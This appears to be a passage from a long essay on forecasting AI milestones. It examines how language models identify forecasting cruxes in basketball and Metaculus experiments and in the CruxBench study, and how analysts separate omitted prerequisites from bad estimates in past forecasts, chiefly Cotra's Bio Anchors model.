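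They collected cruxes in three ways. The first was to have a model name them without seeing any rollout. The second was to extract them from a single rollout. The third, which took the most compute, was to produce many rollouts, compare every pair, and record the factual points on which the two conflicted.

The forecasts covered 59 games in the American college basketball tournament and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. For basketball, GPT-5.4-nano first wrote three scouting reports on each team. Each of the nine rollouts for a game used one report on each team. The same model named the advance cruxes after reading all six reports. On Metaculus, each of about 30 rollouts did its own web search, but the model that named the advance cruxes saw only the text of the question. The basketball results are therefore the fairer test of foresight, because a lack of evidence can't explain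 a poor advance list.

For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one advance crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One crux from the rollouts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For the possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, the advance list included whether the company would keep enough cash. The rollouts also covered the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, which the model had read about on the web.

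### How much the lists overlap

To compare two lists, Reber and colleagues drew 25 cruxes from each and pooled them. A small language model scored how closely each pair matched, and a clustering program grouped cruxes that would be settled by the same facts. They measured overlap as the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

A raw overlap is hard to interpret, because a crux alone in its group can never count as shared. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and randomly reassigned the labels "advance" and "rollout" among the 50 cruxes 1,000 times. With 25 labels of each kind, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both, and a group of five has a 95% chance. Averaging over all the groups gives the shuffled baseline.

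| Cruxes compared with those from many rollouts | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| From one rollout, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| From one rollout, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The advance lists fell below their own baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Reber and colleagues describe this as worse than a random shuffle. The baseline is a demanding standard, the overlap expected if both lists were drawn at random from the same pool of cruxes. A model that named 25 irrelevant cruxes would have an overlap of about zero, not 39.2%. The results show that the two lists cover systematically different things, not that the model would do better by guessing.

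Part of the difference is the level of detail. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes from rollouts stated a specific value, such as a number of turnovers, compared with 32% of the advance cruxes. When the researchers requested more specific advance cruxes, the gap between overlap and baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%. Two random halves of the rollout cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the advance and rollout lists did, so the rollout cruxes were not simply too varied for anything to match.

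### One rollout or many

Cruxes from a single rollout came much closer to the full set than those in a list requested beforehand. On Metaculus, they matched the full set about as well as a random sample would. In basketball, the groups containing a crux from the single rollout held 28.6% of the cruxes from many rollouts, compared with 37.8% after shuffling. Reading one answer carefully therefore reveals more of what the forecast depends on than requesting a list beforehand, but still misses most of it.

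Two rollouts produced a median of 4 distinct basketball cruxes and nine produced 28, an increase of about 3.4 per added rollout with no sign of levelling off. Five rollouts produced 61% of the combined total from all nine, and seven produced 83%. The total was still rising at nine rollouts, so the true coverage was lower than these percentages.

The Metaculus total seemed to level off at about five distinct cruxes, but that number probably depends on how coarsely the clustering program grouped them, so the list may not be complete. Some smaller sets of rollouts gave more distinct cruxes than all twelve rollouts used in that count, and adding rollouts should not make known cruxes disappear.

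Reber and colleagues are more confident of the direction of their result than of its size. The advance lists did worse than the baseline for all four model families they tried and at three levels of matching strictness. But a second sample of advance cruxes changed the Metaculus gap by about 10 points, and using a different model to extract the basketball cruxes changed that gap by about 11. They also chose the matching instructions by agreement with another language model's judgments rather than people's. Perhaps most importantly, the percentages count every crux equally. If the cruxes missing from the advance lists would hardly have changed the forecasts, the omissions matter much less than the percentages suggest.

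Some of the basketball cruxes may also be artifacts of the setup. One scouting report might mention the 23 turnovers while another leaves them out, so two rollouts can differ because they had different information. A person with all six reports could look up the answer.

### Choosing informative sub-questions

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction markets to measure roughly how much a sub-question matters. The researchers took 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, leaving out sport, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, eight models read up to ten news articles and wrote one sub-question that should have an answer within a 30-day window. An AI agent later searched the news for the answer and the time it became known. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

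They call these sub-questions cruxes too, but with a different meaning from Reber's. Here a good crux is one whose answer changes people's beliefs about the main question. Its value of information, the measure that the Forecasting Research Institute used for its interview questions, is

H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀).

H measures uncertainty in bits and is highest, at 1, for a probability of 50%. The current probability of the main event is p, the probability that the crux comes true is q, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the main event if the crux comes true and if it doesn't. Dai and colleagues can observe only one of p₁ and p₀ in the market, because the crux either comes true or doesn't. They therefore estimate the average score for all of a model's cruxes from the price changes that occurred. A crux that nobody could settle scores zero.

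Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. Picking a random hour in the window instead of a crux gave 0.007 bits (50% to about 55%), and picking the best hour with hindsight gave 0.129 bits (50% to about 71%). Even without correcting for eight comparisons, only Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight figure isn't a realistic target, because the biggest price move may follow news that nobody could have foreseen.

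The models succeeded in writing questions that could be settled 86% to 95% of the time. They had more difficulty choosing the right event and defining it well. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Opus 4.6's proposed crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's was nearly the same but also required the suspect to be charged. Two arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits.

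This similarity was typical, as cruxes from different models for the same question had an average similarity of 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. Combining lists from several models may therefore add fewer new items than expected from the number of lists. But among the most similar pairs in which both cruxes included a numerical threshold, 84% had different thresholds, which makes it hard to count matches between lists.

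Better general-purpose models wrote better cruxes. Across the eight models, crux quality had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of overall capability. All eight are older than today's strongest models, so newer models may well have improved on 0.016.

Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the true answers to the cruxes. The answers to Opus 4.6's cruxes improved these models' average Brier score on the main questions from 0.198 to 0.176. A true answer removes all error in estimating that crux, but most of the inaccuracy remained, so it must have had other causes, such as events that the crux didn't cover or poor judgment about what the answer implied.

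### Why a crux is not a prerequisite

A crux, like the events from the expert interviews, can be informative without being necessary. For example, the Louvre jewels could have turned up without any arrest. A necessary prerequisite also need not be a crux, as an imaginary set of ten rollouts about the superhuman coder shows.

| Item | Prerequisite? | Crux between rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling large codebases, which all ten rollouts rate at 95% | Yes | No, because they agree |
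| Coordinating many AI agents, which none of the ten mentions | Yes, if the milestone needs it | No, because nobody raises it |
| Whether time horizons double every 89 or 207 days, on which they split five to five | No, this is an estimate | Yes |

The second row matters most for finding omissions. Comparing rollouts can reveal a missing item only if at least one rollout includes it. The third row is a disagreement about how fast a listed capability will improve, so a list of cruxes includes both items missing from some forecasts and different estimates of the same item. The 13.4% overlap in basketball therefore doesn't measure how many prerequisites a model would leave out.

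Rollouts can still help to build a list of prerequisites. A forecaster could have a model forecast the milestone many times, collect everything that any rollout treats as necessary, and then remove the unnecessary items. If new prerequisites are still appearing after the ninth rollout, the list is incomplete. If they have stopped appearing, the list may still lack prerequisites that the model does not generate.

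### Models compared with people

On whole questions, the betting market in Dai and colleagues' data was much more accurate than the models. Its median price had a Brier score of 0.116, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.195. This gap may overstate the market's advantage, because traders could use any source while the models had at most ten articles, and the median can include prices from days after the models had to answer. The comparison also covers only the final probability, so it doesn't show whether traders had better lists or better estimates.

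Other comparisons give mixed results. Schoenegger and colleagues noted in 2025 that the best models still trailed the combined forecasts of experienced forecasters on a standard benchmark. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with suitable tools approached or matched human accuracy. The result depends on which people a study compares the models with, how many of their forecasts it combines, and what information the models can look up.

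Models do compare well with people at writing items that someone can check. A human expert found that 3 of 100 questions from the FutureSearch system had no valid answer, and Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for the whole set, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus. Other AI agents and a search for duplicates had already removed almost nine-tenths of the original 14,073 questions. Even so, a model could help turn vague items on an expert's list, such as "flexible memory", into events with a test and a date.

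None of these five studies had models and experts make estimates for the same list of prerequisites, and none was designed to test forecasts of AI milestones. A study could do both by choosing a milestone due within about a year, such as a certain score on a new benchmark, and getting one list of prerequisites from experts and another from a model. Experts and models would then each make estimates for both lists, giving four forecasts per milestone.

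If the model's forecasts were much worse than the experts' with either list, its estimates would be the main problem. If both did worse with the model's list, the list would be the problem. The researchers would need dozens of milestones, since one outcome is weak evidence. They would also have to keep the experts from seeing the model's list before writing their own, and give both sides the same evidence, or differences in research would again be hard to separate from differences in the lists.

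## Telling omissions from bad estimates in past forecasts

An analyst can investigate a wrong forecast by keeping its list of prerequisites, replacing each estimate with what happened, and recalculating the total. The change in the total is the part of the error caused by poor estimates. Any remaining error comes from a missing item, an unnecessary item or the rule for combining the estimates.

Suppose a forecaster listed three gaps that AI systems had to cross one after another to reach a milestone, but left out a fourth. The durations are in months.

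| Gap | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Unlisted | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 40 | 16 |

With the actual durations, the three listed gaps add up to 30 months instead of 24. Bad estimates therefore account for 6 months of the 16-month error, and the omission accounts for the other 10.

A second analyst might decide that the unlisted work belonged to the third gap. By that count, the gap took 25 months instead of 12, and all 16 months count as estimation error. Both analysts have the same records but disagree about where the third gap ended. If the forecaster had defined that gap with a test, the analysts could check whether AI systems passed it before or after the extra ten months.

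Errors can also cancel out. If AI systems never had to cross the second gap, the milestone would arrive after 34 months, 10 months late, because the 6 months saved on an unnecessary item would offset the 6 months of underestimates. Overlapping work would add a combination error. If the first and third gaps overlapped by 4 months, the milestone would arrive 4 months sooner than the sum of the actual durations.

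This method suits durations and growth rates better than probabilities. Once the deadline has passed, each prerequisite has either arrived or not, so the analyst can replace its probability only with 1 or 0. Making those replacements in 2043 for the ten steps behind the 0.4% forecast would not show whether 60% was a good estimate for any of them.

### A forecast built on computing power

Analysts have used a similar method on Bio Anchors, the model in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Its milestone is transformative AI, which Cotra defined in Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

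Cotra did not list the capabilities that such AI would need. She treated computing power as the main constraint and estimated when a developer could afford enough of it to train a transformative system. That happens when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency = operations required with 2020 algorithms.

Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and doubles whenever better methods halve the computation needed for the same result.

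The right-hand side was the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the comparisons with biology, or anchors, that Cotra used.

| Basis for the requirement | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a neural network with the brain's processing power (three versions) | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ | 65% in total |
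| The same processing power, with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The three neural network versions differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the system. This amount, called the effective horizon, is measured by how long a person would take to absorb the same experience. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

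The last row is a remainder for the possibility that every anchor is too low. A higher requirement can only make the forecast later, so this row doesn't allow for surprises that would make it earlier.

Cotra extended trends to estimate the left-hand side. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years. Together, these estimates implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

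### Which estimates held up

By early 2026, many forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares Cotra's inputs to Bio Anchors with later data. He uses figures from Epoch AI and a 2025 report card by John Crox, which mainly covers Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors.

Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She left out the length of training runs, which also affects how much computation a developer gets from its chips. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year. According to the later data, it grew by about 200% a year, which means it roughly tripled.

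According to Alexander, Cotra expected the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. An analyst can find how much each input contributed to this error by converting growth rates into doublings per year. A threefold increase is 1.58 doublings. Doublings add up in the same way as the months in the first example.

| Doublings per year | Expected | Measured | Shortfall |
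|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.38 | 1.58 | 1.21 |
| Everything else | 1.47 | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| Total | 1.85 | 3.42 | 1.57 |

The figures are rounded, so some don't add up exactly. Algorithms account for about 77% of the shortfall. Alexander reports that the smaller errors all went in the same direction, so the omitted run length accounts for at most the remaining 23%.

The shortfall in Davidson's model is split more evenly between algorithms and computing power. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox puts the growth Davidson expected at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Davidson's settings imply that algorithms would improve by roughly 23% a year, against a measured 200%. On these figures, algorithms explain about 57% of the shortfall. Estimates of computing power therefore matter more in this model than Alexander's account of the two forecasts suggests.

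### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

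Cotra lengthened this to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as image recognition, but not for transformative AI, because nobody has built it yet. She also thought that transformative AI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

This adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the shortfall in algorithmic progress. It lowered the study's rate from 0.75 doublings a year (halving every 16 months) to 0.4 (halving every two and a half years), while the measured rate was 1.58. Most of the rest of the shortfall arises because the study's rate was already lower than the measured one. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, but not for the most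 advanced AI systems.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of algorithmic progress in large language models. Epoch AI's figure implies that the computation needed for a given result halves about every 8 months, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei implies 6 months, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues implies 7.5. These agree well, but the rate an analyst substitutes for Cotra's is still an estimate, and it depends on what the analyst measures.

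In computer chess, the choice of target changes whether hardware or software seems to have contributed more. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of Cotra's report, quotes Paul Christiano's comments on the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern software could have won with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's costs more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have contributed much more. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software seems much more important, because the old programs could not reach it even with vastly more computation.

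### Was run length really missing?

Whether Cotra omitted run length depends on the definition of spending. Alexander defines it as money for chips and data centres. Under that definition, a company can double a run's computation without spending more by using the same chips for twice as long, so run length needs its own line on the list.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) defines spending as the dollars available for computation in the largest training run. A company that rents chips pays about twice as much to use them for twice as long, so this definition already includes the cost of a longer run. If runs turn out longer or shorter than expected, the error is therefore a bad estimate of an item that was on the list.

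Cotra also left out the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research. Alexander reports that adding this feedback in Davidson's 2023 model moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. But Alexander thinks this feedback had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain why progress exceeded Cotra's expectations between 2020 and 2025. METR's November finding about Anthropic suggests that the effect has since become substantial, so an analyst who repeats the exercise in 2030 may attribute more of the error to this omission.

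### From growth rates to dates

Converting a shortfall in growth into years raises a further problem, because the result depends on which estimate the analyst corrects first. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 systems to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a constant 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing that distance takes 21.6 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 11.7. (Cotra's model gives a later date because it assumes that growth eventually slows.)

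Correcting the algorithmic estimate first shortens the forecast by 8.5 years, and correcting everything else then shortens it by another 1.4. In the opposite order, correcting everything else shortens it by 3.6 years and correcting the algorithmic estimate by another 6.4. The order matters because the forecast divides a distance by a speed, so each further increase in speed reduces the time by less. The algorithmic estimate therefore accounts for between 6.4 and 8.5 years of the total correction of about ten years.

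This calculation supports Alexander's claim that one better estimate would have brought Bio Anchors close to current forecasts. But Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and Crox's own recalculation needed another change to reach 2030.

| Changes to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
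| A lower computing requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox forecasts about 2030 overall, after considering several scenarios and allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. If an analyst corrects the growth rates first, that correction shortens the forecast by about five years, and lowering the requirement shortens it by another six. In the opposite order, lowering the requirement shortens it by eight years and correcting the growth rates by only three.

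The growth rates come from data, but the new requirement rests largely on judgment. Crox lowered it from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in computation and algorithmic efficiency combined. He acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. If the figure is 1% and the increase needed is a hundred times larger, the requirement rises to 10³⁵. About half of the change in Davidson's forecast comes from lowering the requirement, which replaced one judgment with another.

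David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment relayed by Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, raises a separate problem with Cotra's requirement, which relied on her estimate that AI systems in 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She reached this figure partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. But even at Cotra's own rate of progress, algorithms improve about 256-fold in 20 years, so the same figure cannot be right for all of 2000, 2020 and 2040. If 300 was too high for 2020, some of the error that analysts attribute to slow growth may come from the starting point instead.

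### Cotra's own explanation

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The reasons she listed did not include a higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress based on new measurements.

Her first reason was that she had adopted an easier milestone. In 2020, she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022, she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate other sciences. This change is not one of the four kinds of error, because it altered what she was forecasting, and any comparison of the two medians has to allow for that before judging the estimates.

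Cotra's second reason was that one of her prerequisites may have been unnecessary. She had assumed transformative AI would need to master unfamiliar skills efficiently, as a person can with a new branch of mathematics. Teaching a system to do this might require many long learning tasks, so the assumption had raised her estimate of the effective horizon to several hours. In 2022, she thought AI systems could greatly accelerate AI research without this ability and acquire it later. Khoja and Hiscott, by contrast, treat a similar ability, continual learning, as the main remaining bottleneck to AGI. We will know that Cotra was right to drop the requirement only if transformative AI arrives without efficient learning.

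Cotra also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed, the combined effect of three corrections by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. At her long-run growth rates, spending, prices and algorithms together double the useful computation available 1.3 times a year, so a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the forecast by about two and a half years. Alexander's comparison of growth rates doesn't include this error because it affects only the starting point.

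Cotra and Alexander therefore give different explanations for the same late forecast, partly because they wrote at different times. Cotra was explaining why she had changed her mind after two years, whereas Alexander had nearly six years of data.

### Would a better estimate have changed the conclusion?

Replacing one estimate shows what the model would have produced if the other inputs had stayed the same. A reader commenting on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten doubts that they would have. The reader suggests that social pressure may have more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader means the motivated thinking that most people do, not deception.

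Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with the algorithmic estimate because she had only one suitable study. Rounding that study's figure up would still have left her date much too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her forecast in about five ways without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020.

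Other evidence on this question is mixed. Cotra acknowledged an incentive to revise her forecast slowly, because a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgment. She also said that most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and that she had heard constant criticism over the previous two years that her dates were too late. She revised her forecast towards the views around her, but did so before the release of ChatGPT made forecasts of early dates much more popular.

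In 2022, Alexander was suspicious that four of the six versions of the model gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to other forecasts at the time, even though the estimated requirements differed by 17 orders of magnitude. Exponential growth explains some of this agreement. At Cotra's long-run growth rates, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast by only about two and a half years, so very different requirements can give fairly similar dates without anyone steering the result.

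The same review shows how an informal sensitivity test can miss an important input. Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs together, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He assumed faster algorithmic progress but less favourable spending, economic growth and hardware progress, so the changes partly cancelled out. Changing one input at a time would have avoided this, as long as the range for algorithmic progress extended to a threefold increase each year.

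### A new way of using computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different objection to Bio Anchors. He argued that researchers would probably reach AGI with methods that use computing power in unfamiliar ways, so forecasters could not learn much from the brain's computation or from a steady rate of algorithmic improvement. If he is right, the model omits an important route to AGI, and a better estimate of the growth rate would not fix it.

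Alexander replies that no such shift had happened by early 2026. The main candidate for one is the reasoning model, introduced in September 2024, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Cotra's model covers the computation for training a system but not for running it. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, but by only 6 among models that don't reason this way.

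The gap makes computation at the time of use a plausible omission from Cotra's list. Alexander thinks its effect is too small to matter beside a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. The comparison between 14 and 6 may also exaggerate the effect, since companies have put much of their effort into reasoning models, and other models would probably have improved faster with more of it. An analyst who defines algorithmic progress broadly enough to include reasoning would again find only a bad estimate.

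### Older forecasts with missing or unnecessary items

In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Like Cotra, he extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain. According to Alexander's 2022 review, computers reached the power he had projected for 2010 two years early, in 2008. Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ in Cotra's report. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold increase takes ten years, so replacing his estimates of both hardware progress and the brain's computing power moves his forecast to 2018.

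Human-level AI did not exist in 2018 either, so the mistakes in these two estimates don't explain the whole error. Moravec's forecast also left out the computation needed for training. A computer that can run a finished AI system may be far too slow to train it. In 2022, the supercomputer that Alexander used as an example performed 10¹⁷ operations per second, ten times the speed needed to run a human-level system in Cotra's model. It would still have needed about 300,000 years to perform 10³⁰ operations, the lowest neural network estimate of training computation in Alexander's summary.

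Training therefore looks like an omission, but Yudkowsky thinks Moravec made a more basic mistake. Moravec had no good reason to assume that AI would need as much computing power as the brain, just as nobody would assume that it must run on the brain's 20 watts. On this view, Moravec correctly listed enough computing power for human-level AI as a prerequisite but misestimated the amount.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employed radiologists. His reasoning relied on one prerequisite, reading scans better than a person. If AI systems can now do this for every kind of scan, then replacing radiologists must require something else, such as examining patients, advising other doctors or taking legal responsibility for a diagnosis.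 If they can do it only for some kinds, Hinton may just have estimated the date badly. To tell which is true, an analyst would need test results for every type of scan that radiologists read. Employment figures wouldn't help, because hospitals would still employ radiologists in both cases.

Chess is a clearer case. People once believed that a machine would need general intelligence to play at champion level. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of positions. Deep Blue could do almost nothing else, so champion-level chess did not require general intelligence. A forecast based on when general intelligence would arrive would have been far too late, even if that estimate was accurate.

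One success was enough to settle the chess case, because if a system reaches a milestone without a listed capability, the milestone never required it. An omission is harder to prove, because the analyst has to show that AI systems had every listed capability and still fell short. Forecasters who define the capabilities loosely can usually say that systems hadn't fully achieved one of them. Post-mortems may therefore identify unnecessary prerequisites more reliably than missing ones.

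### Forecasts without an outcome, and hindsight

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet compare Cotra's date with the true one. Alexander measures her error as the difference between her median and the date forecasters were predicting in early 2026. His comparison of growth rates is sound evidence that she underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show that her final date was 20 years too late.

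If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median would be right even though she underestimated growth, and a model with corrected growth rates would have predicted it many years too early. Analysts would have to conclude that the real requirement was much higher than current estimates or that the list had omitted a serious obstacle. Either error would have offset the underestimate of growth in the 2020 model. The revisions to the superhuman coder forecast have the same limitation, since they also compare one forecast with another.

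Analysts explaining a failed forecast also already know the outcome. They can easily call the cause an obvious omission, and the original list seldom defines its items well enough to prove them wrong. Criticism made beforehand is therefore stronger evidence. Years before the retrospective, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on a single study of image recognition and had researched that part of the model least. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, although he had two more years of data. He also warned that the model's forecast was too confident because it used single values where it should have used ranges.

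Ranges might have helped even if Cotra had kept the same central estimate. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. She would have given early dates more weight if she had allowed for algorithms improving two or three times as fast. A formal sensitivity analysis might also have shown how much her forecast depended on that rate of improvement.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. People remember the forecasts by Moravec, Hinton and the chess sceptics, and Silver's forecast about Trump, because they were wrong. A collection like this over-represents errors that make good stories, so counting the causes would not show which are most common. A fairer sample would include every decomposition published in a given year, even the accurate ones, because an accurate total can contain errors that cancel. Before seeing the outcomes, the analysts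 would also have to agree on a definition for each item and on the order in which to replace the estimates.
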